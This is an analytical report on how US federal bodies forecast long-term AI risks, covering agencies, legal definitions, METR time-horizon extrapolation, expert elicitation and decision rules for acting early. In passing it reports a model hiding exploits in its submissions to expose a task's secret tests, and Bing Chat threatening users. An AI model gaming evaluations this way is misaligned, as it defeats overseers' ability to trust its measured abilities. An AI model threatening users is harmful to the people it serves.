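# Long-term AI trends and emerging risks that US federal policy has to anticipate

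## Who looks ahead in the federal government, and which trends they have named

Long-term AI trends are changes in artificial intelligence whose main effects on policy are years away. Since 2016, US federal bodies have repeatedly named six: systems that can do many kinds of task instead of one, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each step, catastrophic misuse, job loss, rising electricity demand, and AI that helps build more AI. Officials can count cases of harms that already occur, such as AI-assisted fraud, but for long-term trends they have to act on a forecast or wait.

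The federal bodies that forecast AI trends and risks are a White House office and its councils, three agencies that serve Congress, the intelligence community, a testing center in the Commerce Department, and commissions that Congress sets up for a few years. Congress has put no single agency in charge of this work.

### The bodies and the force of their papers

Most of what these bodies publish is not legally binding. Congress can bind agencies and companies by statute, but it has rarely done so for AI. Members have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills.

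A president can bind agencies by executive order, but only until a successor revokes it. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 contained over 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, rank below executive orders but also bind agencies. They can be just as short-lived; OMB replaced its two 2024 AI memoranda in April 2025.

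Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on the effects of science and technology and to coordinate federal research. It does not regulate AI developers. OSTP oversees the National Science and Technology Council, where cabinet secretaries and heads of science agencies meet. Outsiders serve on two purely advisory groups, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025, and the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created through a 2020 law.

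GAO audits agencies and makes recommendations, which agencies do not have to follow. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. By July 2025 three of the agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. Officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors for GAO's 2025 review, although OSTP sent written comments.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, explains issues to members of Congress and sets out options without recommending one. Its work closely follows the legislative and executive agenda. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, on June 2, 2026, and CRS had *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ready for members five weeks later. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) catalogues papers under twelve headings, including elections, finance, health care and patents. It lists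 papers on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with tools such as a browser, under defense. No heading covers the growth of general capability itself.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost and projects the federal budget ten years ahead, with a longer outlook of about thirty years. It makes no policy recommendations, but its estimates have more influence than most advice because Congress uses them to judge whether a bill breaks congressional budget rules. The office considers AI through its effects on growth, wages and tax revenue.

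The intelligence agencies write for the president and Congress and have no authority over American AI companies. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress an assessment of worldwide threats each year, and part of it is public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, with the developers' agreement, but they cannot forbid a release.

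Temporary commissions have the least lasting influence, because no staff remain to argue for their recommendations. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October, but its best-known figure, a proposed minimum of $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, stayed in use. In May 2024, four senators adopted it in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and asked the Senate to reach that level "as soon as possible". Federal spending was still short of it three years after the commission's report.

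### How the capacity has come and gone

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely consequences of new technologies before members had to legislate on them. The office produced about 750 studies. A new Republican majority defunded it in 1995, but Congress never repealed the law that established it, so a later Congress could revive the office by funding it again.

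GAO filled part of the gap. It began technology assessments as a pilot in 2002 and formed a permanent science and technology team in 2019. That team assessed AI agents in 2025 and has started a separate series on technologies further off. GAO describes the foresight method for the series in *Science and Technology Trends* (2025), a project entry from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices. Analysts look about ten years ahead to identify possible paths of development, then uses and implications, and then offer considerations for planning.

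GAO's first *On the Horizon* report covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, *On the Horizon* (2026), published on April 2, covers brain implants that augment healthy people, general-purpose robots, and the removal of debris from orbit. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, GAO chose these three partly because they were shifting from specialized use to general use across many tasks. AI has helped drive all three. GAO credits it with letting implants interpret brain signals in real time and letting robots navigate disaster zones.

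General-purpose AI seems to fit that criterion better than anything on the list, yet neither report is about AI. The likely reason is that the series is meant to cover technologies that are, as Sterling Thomas of GAO said in a video, "far enough out that popular media isn't talking about them yet". AI no longer fit that description in 2026.

The intelligence community looked furthest ahead. From 1997, its National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, an unclassified study of the world roughly fifteen to twenty years ahead, about every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization of her office, and press reports said that it closed the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote the series. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had violated the standards for intelligence analysis, but it did not publish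 the draft, so outsiders cannot check that claim. The closure ended the community's regular public studies of the next two decades. The annual threat assessment still appears, but it focuses on the coming year.

### The legal definition, and "Super Intelligence"

Federal law relies mainly on the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The Act defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to form options for information or action. President Trump adopted this definition in his January 2025 order on AI leadership (Federal Register, 2025).

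The definition is broad enough to cover both a spam filter and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. It does not depend on how general a system is, how long it can work unsupervised or how much computing went into its training. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development changed its own definition in March 2024, partly in response to general-purpose and generative AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, that version covers content generation and accounts for differences in autonomy between systems. Congress has not made a similar change, so a lawmaker who wants a duty to fall only on the most capable systems has to add a further test to the statutory definition.

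President Trump's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (Executive Order 14434), which he signed on September 29, 2026, aims to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. For now, the new term has the same definition as artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Statutes keep the old term, and so do regulations, contracts and grants issued before the order. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) stresses that the order imposes nothing on private parties and has no penalty.

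The term "Super Intelligence" is confusing because it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Sanders and Casar use a version of that older sense in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a somewhat lower bar. The executive branch's usage also covers spam filters, so when an agency writes about "SI" after September 2026, a reader cannot infer that it expects superhuman machines. The same applies to the "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, which Carter (2026) reported on in October in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

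The definition itself may change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send the president draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The draft has to address whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing one. Lawyers writing on the legal-news site Mondaq think the administration may expand the current definition to include frontier technologies, because the order refers to technology that goes beyond imitating or automating human intelligence.

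The deadline was November 28, 2026, and no proposal had appeared in news coverage by November 29. Kratsios may still have met it, because, as Arnold & Porter observe, the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public. Either way, only Congress can change the statute.

In late November, the president said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. The order does not apply to Congress's own agencies, and the Congressional Research Service was still using "artificial intelligence" on November 20.

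### The trends on record

Five documents show what federal bodies had published by early 2025. *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, presents scenarios of the world in 2040 rather than a single prediction. The National Security Commission's final report came out the same month and is mostly about competition with China. The Senate roadmap of May 2024 followed nine closed forums that senators moderated and more than 150 experts attended. A bipartisan House task force of 24 members reported in December 2024. The fifth document is the March 2025 edition of the Annual Threat Assessment.

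"Loss of control" in the table means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

| Trend | Document | Year | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | *Global Trends 2040* | 2021 | Runaway AI is a possible threat to human survival, beside engineered pandemics and nuclear war |
| Catastrophic misuse | National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | AI could help an attacker engineer a more lethal pathogen |
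| Autonomy in weapons | National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | Only people should authorize the use of nuclear weapons |
| General capability and job loss | Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group | 2024 | Increasingly capable general-purpose AI may displace workers, and Congress should develop a policy response |
| Electricity demand | House task force | 2024 | Growing demand from AI data centers is a challenge for the power grid |
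| Rivalry between states | Annual Threat Assessment | 2025 | China aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 |

These findings show a direction but give little indication of speed. The only target year in the last column, 2030, comes from Beijing's strategy and is not an estimate of what AI will be able to do by then. The Senate roadmap is also limited as a forecast because it was meant to record areas of consensus. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" as one of the concerns that brought the senators together. On jobs, it calls for exploration of the problem and a policy framework, but does not estimate how many workers might lose their jobs or when. To improve measurement, it asks for the Energy Information Administration to include data centers in its regular surveys, and it welcomes a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics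 track automation's effect on work.

### What agencies have to do now

The duties in force look quite different from the table. GAO found 94 government-wide AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda as of July 2025. GAO sorted them by the body responsible. Sorted by subject for this report, 57 of them, or about 61 percent, concern agencies' own use of AI, their purchases of it or the training of their staff. Those 57 are all 15 requirements for OMB, all three for the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, and 39 of the 51 that apply to agencies generally. A few of these classifications are debatable, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

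Typical duties are publishing a yearly inventory of AI uses, appointing a chief AI officer and writing contract terms on data and privacy. Eleven of these duties apply only to "high-impact" uses, such as testing before deployment and giving people a way to appeal a decision. The other 37 requirements cover research funding, technical standards, education, coordination and advice.

A handful of the listed federal requirements concern the future of AI. OMB's training program for federal staff must include future trends in AI, and an interagency committee must update a strategic plan for AI research at least every three years. The National AI Advisory Committee must advise the president on thirteen topics. The third is the state of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks), which no other listed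 requirement mentions. The fourth includes the possible consequences of workers losing jobs to technology. The interagency committee must consider the advisers' recommendations, but no listed requirement obliges anyone to do more than that if the advisers report rapid progress.

GAO's count omits some forward-looking duties. It includes only requirements with government-wide scope or implications, so it excludes tasks that concern a single department. It also stops at July 2025, about five months before Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence.

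## How forecasting a trend differs from planning for a present harm

Planning for a present harm starts with a count of cases, such as the FBI's count of AI-assisted fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers used AI to clone voices, forge identity documents and make fake videos of relatives or public figures. The average loss was about $39,900, compared with about $20,700 across all 1,008,597 complaints, for which PPC Land gives total losses of $20.877 billion.

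The FBI's count of AI-assisted fraud is probably too low. The bureau acknowledged this possibility, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It confirmed AI's role in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, but a victim who spoke to a cloned voice may never learn it was fake. Officials do know the likely direction of the error, and they will be able to compare the figure with another year of complaints.

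### The ordinary calculation

Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to estimate the benefits and costs of a major rule before they issue it, and OMB's Circular A-4 explains how. OMB replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023. President Trump then revoked the Biden order that led to the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), and in January 2025 his Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to bring back the 2003 text.

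Take an invented rule that makes banks hold large first-time transfers for a day. Suppose that it would stop a fifth of AI-related losses and cost banks and customers $100 million a year. An analyst multiplies the number of cases by the average loss, which gives $893 million, and then by the share prevented, which gives about $179 million. After subtracting the cost, the rule is worth $79 million a year. It breaks even if it stops 11 percent of the losses, or about 6 percent if true losses are twice the reported ones. The least certain number is the share prevented, and the agency could narrow it down with a trial at a few banks. (The analyst would also have to defend counting stolen money as a loss to society, because Circular A-4 separates transfers between people from real costs.)

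The analyst discounts future effects to their present value. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 2023 version used 2 percent, declining to 1.1 percent for the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The choice of rate matters a lot for distant losses. A $100 billion loss thirty years away is worth $41 billion today at 3 percent but only $13 billion at 7 percent. If the loss is five years away, the figures are $86 billion and $71 billion. For AI losses that may come within a few years, the discount rate therefore matters much less than the probability that the loss happens.

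### What is missing for a trend

Nobody can calculate that probability from a count, because the count is zero for the worst outcomes on the federal list, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Zero cases over a short period rule out very little. Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, about four years ago. If the annual probability of a catastrophe were constant, four years without one would be compatible with a probability as high as 53 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (That is the value of p at which (1 − p)⁴ equals 0.05.)

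The probability is also unlikely to stay constant, since models in 2026 can do things that models in 2022 could not. A good safety record can mislead engineers even when the technology hardly changes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

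Finally, a trend may stall before it causes the predicted harm, in which case a measure against it may have prevented nothing. A rule against existing fraud will at least have prevented some fraud, even if it turns out to be too expensive.

The 2003 circular allows for this kind of uncertainty. An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefit can calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to break even. For example, a measure that costs $10 billion and would prevent 60 percent of a $500 billion loss saves $300 billion if the loss is coming, so it pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above 3.3 percent. The circular also lets an agency treat waiting for better data as an option and weigh the harm from delay against the value of the information. Both approaches still require some judgment, informed by forecasts, about how likely the loss is and how soon it might arrive.

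### Extrapolation and METR's time horizon

Extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements to predict when something will happen. It fails when the rate of change shifts or when the measurement stops tracking what officials care about.

The best-known extrapolation in AI comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks that no one has timed, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR's researchers fit a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling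 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour.

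A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer, not how long a model works alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

Forecasting with this measure requires a starting point, a target and a doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The target, a working month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes), is about 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times. METR calculated three doubling times, using data that start at different dates. The last column of the table shows how much warning officials would have if they waited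 for a 16-hour horizon before starting work.

| Doubling time | Data used | Date of a one-month horizon | Time from 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | February 2027 | 10 months |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | September 2027 | 15 months |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | July 2028 | 22 months |

The dates span about seventeen months, and a federal rule usually takes longer than that. In 2009 GAO studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to almost fourteen. An agency that began an average rule when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 would finish in late 2029, after all three dates. So it hardly matters for ordinary rulemaking which doubling time is right, but it matters a great deal for faster measures, such as an executive order or new contract terms, which might be ready by July 2028 but not by February 2027.

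Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a statistical error in which a penalty term made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. The fix cut recent values by up to 20 percent. Cutting the 320-minute starting point by 20 percent adds about a third of a doubling and delays the three dates by one to two months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from 170 minutes moves the middle date about four months later, and starting from 729 moves it about five months earlier.

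A bigger problem is that the target lies far beyond anything METR had measured. In March its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models were mostly the same. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. For instance, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

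METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

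So far, extrapolations from older data have underestimated progress on METR's own tasks. A METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Even the fastest of the three doubling times predicted a twelve-hour horizon only in early March 2026, but METR measured one for Opus 4.6 in February. That result comes from a single model, and METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The rate of improvement may also have risen. In a report of November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

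Some critics doubt that the time horizon is the right measure to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection: AI capability has no natural unit like degrees for temperature, so whether a trend looks straight or curved may depend on the chosen scale. The time horizon is at least measured in hours, which people understand, but ten times the hours need not mean ten times the capability.

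Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's results, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. Its coding agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On METR's suite, a model with a twelve-hour horizon should complete well over half of such tasks. Capability on real work is therefore lower than the benchmark implies, but it has risen quickly since March, when OpenAI's two shares were 23 and 13 percent. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give agents as the models improved.

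A trend line of this kind is good evidence that a capability could arrive in the time it takes to make a federal rule. It is weak evidence of the month in which the capability would arrive, and weaker evidence of how much damage or disruption would follow.

### Expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect probability judgments from specialists. An organizer precisely defines an event and a date, privately asks each expert for a probability, lets the experts compare reasons and revise their answers, and then combines the answers, often by taking the median. The method can address questions that extrapolating a trend can't answer, such as whether a hostile group would use a capability once it had one. In AI, it is best known for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

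Its main weakness is that nobody can check the answers for rare events. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one if the event happens, zero if it does not). If a catastrophe does not happen this year, an expert who gave it 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01. Both scores look excellent, but the $10 billion measure above would be a waste of money at 1 percent and a bargain at 10 percent. A long record of forecasts on everyday questions helps show who is well calibrated in general, but that calibration may not carry over to events without precedent.

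Experts' judgments are also less independent than their number suggests. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters became much more alarmed within a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, said he now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The most influential new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Most of these forecasters were therefore relying on how four METR researchers interpreted evidence that the forecasters could not see. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 percent and complained that many of his peers should have changed their minds months earlier. If he is right, some of November's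 shift was a delayed response to old information.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a story of how events might unfold, given assumptions about what drives them. *Global Trends 2040* used several scenarios for the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, with Kokotajlo as lead author, presented one about AI in much greater detail. Scenarios help planners find gaps in a plan, such as an emergency that no agency has the legal power to handle, without having to agree on a probability.

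Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. Readers who remember one vivid story tend to forget the two-thirds chance that events go differently. The usual remedy is to test a plan against several scenarios that differ in the most important assumption. Zvi applies this to timing, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows or has no fallback if the decisive events come later.

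### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before a harm occurs. Officials choose one in advance, set a threshold and decide what will happen when the measurement crosses it. The 2023 executive order on AI did something like this with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials can use this method without predicting when the harm will occur, but they need an indicator that changes early enough for them to act and that companies cannot easily manipulate or withhold.

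OpenAI's figures on research tasks are a possible indicator of AI that helps build AI, and the company has proposed that laboratories track and publish signs of such self-improvement. However, a single average would hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for running and serving models. An official would have to decide which of these tasks is the bottleneck before setting a threshold.

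Access is the other difficulty. AI companies decide whether to let in outside evaluators such as METR, as Mother Jones points out. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the data could help competitors speed up their research. That may well be true, but it also means that companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide the most informative indicators.

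### When to act before the evidence is in

Suppose that acting now costs C and prevents a share e of a loss L, which will occur with probability p if nobody acts. The alternative is to wait for a clear sign that the loss is coming and then pay the same cost C. By that time the measure prevents only a smaller share, e′. The expected total cost of each choice is:

- acting now: C + p(1 − e)L
- waiting: p(C + (1 − e′)L)

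Acting now is cheaper if

C(1 − p) < pL(e − e′)

The left side is the expected amount wasted on preparing for a loss that never comes, and the right side is the expected loss from acting too late.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a $500 billion loss, and a $10 billion measure would prevent 60 percent of that loss if the government acts now. Acting now wastes an expected $9 billion, because there is a 90 percent chance that the loss never occurs. If acting late would prevent only 20 percent of the loss, waiting adds $20 billion in expected losses, and acting now has the lower expected total cost, at $30 billion against $41 billion. If acting late would still prevent 50 percent, waiting adds only $5 billion in expected losses and has the lower expected total cost, at $26 billion against $30 billion.

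With these numbers, anyone who puts the probability above 17 percent should act now in both cases, and anyone who puts it below 4.8 percent should wait in both. People whose estimates fall on the same side of that range therefore don't need to settle their disagreement about the probability. Within the range, the answer depends on how much a late response can still achieve, so people who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do. How much a late response can achieve depends on lead time. If the sign comes 10 to 22 months before the harm and a rule takes four years, e′ is close to zero for that rule. It may be much higher for powers that Congress has already granted and that an agency can use within weeks.

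The rule's most important assumption is that the sign is clear, meaning that it appears whenever the loss is coming, early enough for the government to respond, and never otherwise. Real indicators are less reliable. In the example where waiting comes out $4 billion ahead, that advantage disappears if the sign fails to appear in one case out of six. False alarms do less damage in this example because each one wastes only the $10 billion. They would have to occur in 44 percent of the cases in which no loss is coming to erase the advantage. Congress may also fail to act on a sign that is clear to specialists, which has the same effect as a missed sign.

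The rule also assumes that the measure costs the same now and later, and that C includes all its side effects, such as useful products that never reach the market. It gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar, which many people would reject for a loss of hundreds of billions, let alone for human extinction. It leaves out partial measures as well. Suppose better monitoring and ready-made emergency powers could enable a late response to prevent 50 percent of the loss instead of 20 percent. The cheapest choice would then cost $26 billion instead of $30 billion, so the preparation would be worth up to $4 billion even if the government never takes the larger measure.

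### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

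Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton, made the main case against forecast-based rules in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. A slow spread would give governments time to see problems and respond, so under the decision rule, a late response would still prevent a large share of the loss. They also think that strict controls on who may build advanced AI would do harm by concentrating the technology in a few companies and creating single points of failure.

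They instead favor resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its source, such as stronger cyber defenses, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are worth having under many different forecasts, so a government does not have to decide which forecast is right.

Casper and colleagues quote an objection to such probabilities from *AI Snake Oil*: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Nobody can validate these probabilities the way an insurer validates accident rates, but a government that waits is also making an assumption about how likely the harm is. With the numbers above, if a late response prevents only 20 percent of the loss, waiting makes sense only if the probability is below 4.8 percent. Resilience reduces the need for a forecast but doesn't remove it, because officials still have to decide how much to spend and on which kinds of damage.

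The expectation of slow change is easier to test. Between March and the autumn of 2026, AI did not transform most workplaces, and Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Inside OpenAI, however, the work agents did each day per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. Adoption can evidently be very fast in an organization that builds the technology and has few outside constraints. This matters little for forecasts about hospitals or courts, but a great deal for forecasts about AI that helps build AI, because that use may need to spread to only a few companies.

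Casper and colleagues agree that evidence should guide policy, but they object to demanding it before acting because the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A government that waits for evidence before acting may therefore never get it, since only a legal duty would make companies produce it.

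The paper also compares current arguments with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. This comparison is weaker because it uses only cases in which the feared harm was real. A fair test would include technologies that people feared and that turned out to be safe. A self-interested argument can also be correct. The paper's stronger objection is that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" rules, did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors.

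The two camps are closer on practical steps than they sound. Casper and his co-authors propose fifteen goals for regulation, all meant to help governments identify and study risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to reduce uncertainty, and several of the seventeen authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Such measures cost little if a trend stalls, and they allow a late response to prevent a larger share of the loss. The camps disagree mainly over expensive measures that are hard to reverse, such as licenses for developers or limits on training.

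Some critics worry that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as fraud and discrimination. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract people from immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more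 about the immediate harms.

The experiments are good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of concern about AI. Governments do have limited hearings, staff and money, so the experiments do not settle the matter for them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention remain open questions. Few of the federal AI requirements that GAO counted deal with future risks, so they give little sign that attention to those risks has distracted from present harms. But nobody knows how Congress would have used its time if it had heard fewer warnings about catastrophe.

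## The 2016 White House report on general-purpose AI

In October 2016 the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A subcommittee with members from 20 departments and agencies wrote it after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of it covers nearer-term issues, such as drones, research funding and biased algorithms. Only a few pages discuss general-purpose AI, but they contain a forecast of when it will be achieved and an argument about how much it should influence policy.

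The council distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI covers a single area, such as translation, image recognition or a strategy game. General AI, or AGI, would behave at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Engineers in 2016 developed separate methods for each narrow problem, and the council thought it was not feasible to turn any of those solutions into general intelligence. It saw a "broad chasm" between the two kinds of AI and thought many decades of research had made little headway in crossing it.

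The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In their cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to broadly match human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036.

### The evidence behind the forecast

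The council based this forecast on expert opinion and the long history of overly optimistic predictions about AI, not on a model or trend line. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

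The report took its survey figures from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which first appeared in 2014. Eighty percent of the respondents thought that human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. These answers fit poorly with the cover letter, because someone who gives even odds by 2040 would rarely call arrival by 2036 very unlikely. About half of the respondents therefore probably saw a substantial chance of arrival within the 20-year window.

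The council reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. But it also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. By that standard, officials should have had little confidence in any 20-year forecast, including their own.

Other experts were closer to the council's view. The research group AI Impacts began its own series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016, and the median answer in the first round was 2061, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

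### Why distant fears were to have little effect on policy

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not those concerns are justified. It said government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. It argued that agencies that learn to handle moderate risks will be better prepared for extreme ones.

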